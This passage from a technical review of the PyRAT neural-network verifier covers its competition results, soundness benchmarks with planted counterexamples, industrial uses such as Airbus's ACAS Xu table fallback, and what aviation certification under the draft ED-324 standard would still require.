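| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 |
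| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 |

PyRAT's total consists of 1,586 proofs and 1,093 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that one of the organisers entered as a baseline, solved 1,551 problems but also gave 14 wrong answers, so simple methods can solve nearly half the problems. Each tool's developers tune its settings for each set of problems, so a newcomer to PyRAT may do worse than these scores suggest.

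α,β-CROWN bounds each neuron by linear expressions and adjusts their slopes by gradient ascent, whereas the slope of PyRAT's ReLU strip is fixed. It also works the sign constraints from its splits directly into the bounds, and it can split on smooth curves as well as on ReLUs. Lemesle and colleagues studied the gap in the 2024 results. PyRAT had about 500 more timeouts than α,β-CROWN, and about 400 of them were on properties that hold. They put this down mainly to problems with many inputs, and concluded that PyRAT's ReLU splitting needed better heuristics and an extension to other non-linear functions.

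Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a newcomer to the competition, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. It combines known techniques, including zonotopes, linear bounds and an integer programming solver, with a fast splitting method for graphics processors that they think may be new. Vibecheck beat PyRAT, which had then been in development for seven years, by 465 points, and the organisers found none of its answers to be wrong.

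In the last two contests, PyRAT ran on different machines, one with 64 processor cores and no graphics processor in 2025 and one with 32 cores and a graphics processor in 2026. The number of CIFAR-100 problems it solved rose from 86 out of 200 to 119, but on small image transformers the number fell from 83 to 70. The software and the exact problems changed too, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the hardware. Proofs that ran on the graphics processor lack the guarantee against rounding errors.

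### Where PyRAT falls behind

The detailed results that Ladner and colleagues published for 2026 broadly fit the pattern of the earlier experiments:

| Problem set | Problems | PyRAT | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| VGG-16 (large image classifier) | 18 | 15 | 18 | 16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 119 | 160 | 158 |
| TinyImageNet (200 image classes) | 200 | 110 | 177 | 178 |
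| Image transformers | 200 | 70 | 123 | 111 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 1 | 36 | 22 |
| Drone stability | 80 | 8 | 80 | 80 |

PyRAT has little room left to improve on the older ACAS Xu benchmark. It took one to three seconds for each of the first 45 problems, whereas the original run times for the whole set ranged from seconds to days. On a new ACAS Xu variant written only in the newer property language, VNN-LIB 2.0, PyRAT proved 40 of 50 properties and came second, ahead of Vibecheck.

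PyRAT solved most of the VGG-16 problems, even though that network has 138 million parameters, more than fifty times as many as the CIFAR-100 network in the developers' experiment. In some of these problems, only one pixel varies. Network size seems to matter less than how many inputs vary and how many ReLUs they make unstable.

The drone problems don't fit this explanation. They have only six inputs and a network of 275 parameters, yet PyRAT found 8 of the 12 counterexamples and none of the 68 proofs. The time limit averaged under half a minute per problem, but both leading tools solved all 80 within it.

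The traffic-sign result is relevant to CEA-List's statement that PyRAT can verify a road-sign network for rain or low light. PyRAT found one counterexample and proved no properties. No other tool proved any either, and α,β-CROWN solved its 36 problems by finding counterexamples. These networks are unusual because they reduce most of their internal values to −1 or 1, so the result doesn't rule out proofs for more ordinary designs. But the properties tested were local robustness, which is simpler than robustness to rain.

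PyRAT's score on the transformers understates its relative position. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, which set the top score of 100. On that scale, PyRAT scored 35 for its 70 proofs and α,β-CROWN scored 61.5. The organisers had little chance of catching a false proof, because the designers had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) report in *SoundnessBench* that the verifier Marabou also claimed a proof for every transformer problem in 2023, and that these results were later found to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

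### How much the clean record proves

PyRAT does not appear in the 2026 table of incorrect results, which helped its ranking. NeuralSAT proved more properties (1,639 to PyRAT's 1,586) but gave 94 wrong answers, and it would have finished ahead of PyRAT without the deductions for them.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that PyRAT had no incorrect results under the strict rule, and two when the organisers also accepted counterexamples that fell short of violating the property by up to a millionth. In both cases PyRAT had claimed a proof, but such a near miss does not show that the proof is wrong.

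Any such record is limited because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and notice a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Zhou and colleagues therefore built problems with planted counterexamples. They chose a point near an input and trained the network to misclassify it while resisting attacks everywhere else. These two aims conflict. If the network is too confident in its error at the planted point, attacks find the point easily, so the training caps that confidence. The training also reuses attacks from recent rounds, because learning to resist new attacks tends to undo resistance to old ones. Finally, the researchers search for the planted points with a stronger attack and discard any it finds.

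The result was 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, mixed with ordinary problems so that developers cannot assume every property is false. A verifier has a bug if it reports a proof of a property that one of these counterexamples disproves. Zhou and colleagues found such bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou.

PyRAT's developers, Lemesle and colleagues, report that it was one of two tools assessed as correct on this benchmark, though a verifier can also pass by answering Unknown. The 2026 competition included 60 problems of the same kind, which allows a partial check. PyRAT gave no wrong answers. It proved 14 properties, as many as any other tool, found 7 counterexamples, and left the other 39 problems undecided. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples but gave one wrong answer, and NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers.

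## Use in industry and in certification

In industry, someone has to decide what the network must do before it can be verified, whereas competition problems come with the property already written. Someone also has to decide afterwards what the proof permits. CEA-List lists three industrial use cases for PyRAT, at the energy engineering company Technip Energies, the carmaker Renault and Airbus. Some are described in more detail than others, and CEA staff wrote or co-wrote most of the published material.

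### Mooring lines on offshore platforms

Mooring lines hold a floating platform in place, and Technip Energies had a neural network for detecting when one of them fails. According to CEA, the company wanted assurance that such networks would work correctly, cope with imprecise sensor data and resist cyberattacks. The network is tiny, with 7 inputs, three hidden layers of 25 neurons and 5 outputs. Lemesle and colleagues checked four functional properties on it, each covering a large region of inputs:

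| Method | Properties proved | Total time | Analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes, one pass | 0 of 4 | 0.13 s | 4 |
| Constrained zonotopes, one pass | 0 of 4 | 0.19 s | 4 |
| Zonotopes, input splitting | 4 of 4 | 94.88 s | 14,124 |
| Constrained zonotopes, input splitting | 4 of 4 | 140.49 s | 4,576 |
| Constrained zonotopes, ReLU splitting | 4 of 4 | 95.25 s | 2,300 |
| Hybrid zonotopes | 4 of 4 | 6.28 s | not reported |

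A single pass fails because the input regions are so large that between 60% and 100% of the ReLUs are unstable. With input splitting, constrained zonotopes need a third as many analyses as plain ones, but each analysis takes about five times as long. Hybrid zonotopes, which left most of the ACAS Xu problems undecided, easily outperform both here because the network has only 75 ReLUs, few enough for the solver to handle the exact description.

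All four proofs succeeded, but Lemesle and colleagues don't specify the properties, so an outsider can't judge how much safety the proofs add. Neither the researchers nor CEA reports whether the network went into service.

### Image classifiers

Confiance.ai, a French programme on trustworthy AI, applied PyRAT to much larger networks. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-100 image, and Lemesle and colleagues note that industrial users may consider even this size small. To handle such images, they had to move the analysis to graphics processors and cut its memory use.

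They also trained the networks using abstract interpretation. This method sends a whole set of altered versions of each training image through the network and adjusts the weights until the worst output in the computed set is acceptable, whereas ordinary training uses only the image itself. The resulting network is easier to verify because the training favours tight bounds. Models trained this way reached 95% accuracy, and PyRAT proved them locally robust on more than 90% of the test images. If both figures refer to the same images, at least 85% of them were both correctly classified and proved robust.

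The strength of this result depends on the size of the change allowed, which Lemesle and colleagues describe only as small. Many image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels. If the allowed change were less than one level, the set around an image would contain no other image that such a file could store, and the proof would be almost worthless. At ten levels, it would be impressive. The paper also doesn't report the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network on the same images. Training of this special kind often lowers accuracy, so without that comparison readers can't tell how much accuracy was lost to reach the 95%.

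Even less is public about Renault. CEA-List describes the work in one line, as assessing the robustness of image-based weld inspection on a production line, and does not mention a property or a result. Lemesle and colleagues do not include Renault in their list of applications. The assessment may not have involved a proof, since CEA-List also has a tool called AIMOS for metamorphic testing, which changes an input in a known way, such as by rotating an image, and checks whether the output responds as it should. The public information therefore does not show that PyRAT proved anything about the weld inspection system.

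Lemesle and colleagues report no results from TRUMPET or AINCEPTION, two of the European projects that helped fund PyRAT. They say the developers are using PyRAT in TRUMPET to check the local robustness of privacy-preserving networks for medicine, but they describe no use of it in AINCEPTION.

### Airbus and the lookup table

The Airbus work concerns ACAS Xu, which looks up the correct advisory every second in tables computed in advance. The tables take up 4 gigabytes, and few memory chips suitable for aircraft are that large. Pagetti (2023), in a talk at the Toulouse AI institute ANITI, said the neural networks that could replace the tables take up 3 megabytes. But the networks only approximate the tables, and they are least accurate at short range, where a wrong turn is most dangerous.

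Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, proposed to keep the networks and add a fallback. Their method works as follows:

1. Cut the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring points of the table.
2. For each box B, try to prove that decisions_N(B) ⊆ decisions_T(B). The left side is the set of advisories the network can give anywhere in B, and the right side is the set of advisories the table gives at the corners of B.
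3. Store the boxes where this fails, along with the table's entries for them. In flight, a small program checks whether the current situation lies in a stored box. If it does, the aircraft uses the table, and otherwise the network.

If the table gives "clear of conflict" at every corner, the network must give that advisory throughout the box. If the table gives a weak left turn at some corners and a strong one at others, the network may give either at any point in the box. In 87% of the boxes, the table allowed only one advisory.

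The input space for horizontal manoeuvres has about 36.8 million boxes. Damour and colleagues fixed the speeds of both aircraft, which reduced the number to 304,000. They first ran DeepPoly, a fast verifier that over-approximates, and then ran two slower, exact verifiers on the undecided boxes. The first step took about 15 minutes per network design, and the second took 48 to 63 hours. The slow boxes were mostly those in which the aircraft has to turn. At the same pace, the exact step would take at least eight months for all speeds, although the boxes are independent and could be checked in parallel.

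The fallback needed little memory. Its list of failed boxes took 974 kilobytes for the networks that Katz and colleagues had studied and about 4 kilobytes for those that Damour and colleagues trained. Damour and colleagues had trained on the entire table and encouraged overfitting, which is normally a fault, because the networks only had to reproduce the table.

PyRAT was first used in this work in a 2024 study by Christophe Gabreau, Augustin Lemesle and six co-authors, which Lemesle and colleagues summarise. The study applied the same method to networks that compute mostly with 8-bit integers. These networks store each value as a whole number between −128 and 127, multiplied by a scale factor. With a scale of 0.1, for example, the value 0.537 becomes 5, which stands for 0.5. This rounding can change a network's decision, so a proof about the original network does not cover the integer version.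 PyRAT therefore analysed the integer network directly, using a safe rule for the conversion to whole numbers, and split the inputs to get tighter bounds. Integer sums are exact, so PyRAT has to account for rounding errors in only a few floating-point steps.

The fallback also suits PyRAT because an Unknown result doesn't reduce safety. If PyRAT can't decide a box, the aircraft uses the table there, which takes some memory. Airbus built a hybrid system that uses the networks wherever PyRAT has verified them. Lemesle and colleagues don't report what share of the input space PyRAT verified, although this determines how much of the table the aircraft still has to carry.

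### The draft aviation standard

The 2024 study also proposed a way to certify the hybrid system under ED-324/ARP6983, a standard that the European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE International are writing together. Existing aviation standards assume that people design software and that each part of the code can be traced to a requirement, but neither assumption holds for trained weights.

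According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the seventh draft required developers to treat the model and the data processing around it as a single unit, with requirements for its performance and the quality of its data. Developers then had to meet objectives for building and checking that unit, which varied with how badly a failure could affect safety. A proof from a tool like PyRAT could serve as evidence for some of these objectives.

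The first edition of the standard will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards. It will also go no higher than assurance level C, the middle of a scale whose top level, A, is for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Developers must assess the hazards first, and they cannot use the standard if the result is level A or B. This could exclude a collision-avoidance system like the one Airbus studied.

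An SAE ballot that closed in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE invited public comments that August (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The committee then aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The 2024 certification approach therefore follows a text that has since changed, and no authority could yet have approved a system under the final version.

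Damour and colleagues organised their evidence in an assurance case of 120 elements. An assurance case is a structured argument that links each claim about a system to the evidence for it. The proofs about boxes support one of its many claims, that the developers have found and dealt with every situation in which the network departs from the table. Gabreau and colleagues (2022) developed this kind of argument further for the coming standard in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*.

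### CAISAR and properties in physical units

Even for ACAS Xu, the property that a verifier checks differs from the one an engineer would write. Property 1 gives the intruder's distance in feet, but another program subtracts a mean from each input and divides by a range before the network receives it. The property files for verifiers normally contain the converted numbers. If the deployed system used a different mean, the proof would cover the wrong region, and the verifier's output would not show the error.

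CAISAR, CEA-List's open-source platform for running several verifiers, addresses this problem. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, describe a specification language in which the user can write the conversion as part of the property. The language also allows arithmetic on inputs, whole datasets and several networks, including one that feeds another. Take two networks N₁ and N₂ and the requirement

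N₂(N₁(x₁), x₁ + ε) + N₁(x₀) > 0

for all x₀, x₁ and ε within given limits. The property format that PyRAT and its competitors used at the time could not express this. CAISAR builds a new network N₃ that takes x₀, x₁ and ε as inputs and carries out the whole calculation on the left. The requirement becomes N₃(x₀, x₁, ε) > 0, which is an ordinary property of a single network. PyRAT's support for VNN-LIB 2.0 has since narrowed this gap for properties that involve several networks.

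Some properties can be written down but not proved in practice. Alberti and colleagues ran PyRAT on ten ACAS Xu properties, each for one network. It proved six when given the converted numbers, but only two when the conversion was written into the property. The other runs timed out, most after about four minutes. The conversion is linear, so zonotopes lose no precision in representing it. Alberti and colleagues attribute the slowdown to CAISAR handling inputs one number at a time, whereas verifiers are built to process large blocks of numbers. PyRAT also failed to settle a property of two chained networks within an hour, and no verifier could decide whether the outputs of two networks always stay within 0.125 of each other, which is the kind of property an engineer would want to check after compressing a network.

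CAISAR can also translate other kinds of models into networks. PyRAT checked ten robustness properties of a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, and its results all matched those of SAVer, a verifier made for such models. PyRAT took about 20 seconds per property, roughly 450 times as long as SAVer.

### What a certifier still needs

A certifier needs a reason to believe that the property being verified is the right one. Damour and colleagues consider Katz and colleagues' ten ACAS Xu properties insufficient for certification, partly because they have no explicit link to the collision-avoidance standard. Agreement with the table is a better property because the standard includes the table, but Damour and colleagues still added simulated encounters to compare the networks with the table in operation. Where the corners of a box have different advisories, their rule accepts any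 of those advisories anywhere in the box, a choice that also has to be justified. The published accounts describe no comparable official reference for the mooring-line network or the image classifiers.

The analysed network must also match the one on board. *CoDANN II* (2021), by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the company Daedalean, makes it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold outside the development environment. PyRAT analyses a model file, which other software then turns into code for a particular chip. That software may add numbers in a different order, which can change the result of a floating-point sum. In the 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice leaves it unchanged, while adding the two ones together first gives 16,777,218. Integer sums don't depend on the order as long as they stay within range, which is another advantage of Airbus's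 8-bit networks. The PyRAT developers plan to work on embedded networks with Aidge, a French open platform for putting AI on such hardware.

Finally, the certifier has to trust the verifier. In aviation, a tool that replaces a required check normally has to be qualified itself if nobody verifies its output. Lemesle and colleagues mention no such qualification for PyRAT, and outsiders can't freely inspect the code because it is closed. PyRAT's good results in competitions and on planted counterexamples help, but they are for networks other than the one being certified. Certification files also need more than a verdict. *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE* lists input data, assumptions and techniques among the things to document, which for a PyRAT proof would include the version, the processor and the settings.

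Running a second verifier on the same property is one safeguard, and CAISAR makes this easy. When Alberti and colleagues did so, the Python version of the verifier Marabou reported a counterexample to property 10, which Marabou itself had proved. Comparing verifiers can't catch a mistake in CAISAR's translation, because every verifier would receive the same wrong problem.

A certifier could also check the proof without trusting the program that found it. PyRAT can save the splits it made. A separate checker could then confirm that the smaller boxes cover the whole input set and analyse each one again, without searching for good splits. With constrained zonotopes, the checker could also reuse PyRAT's multipliers. Such a checker could be much smaller than PyRAT and open to inspection, but Lemesle and colleagues do not describe one.
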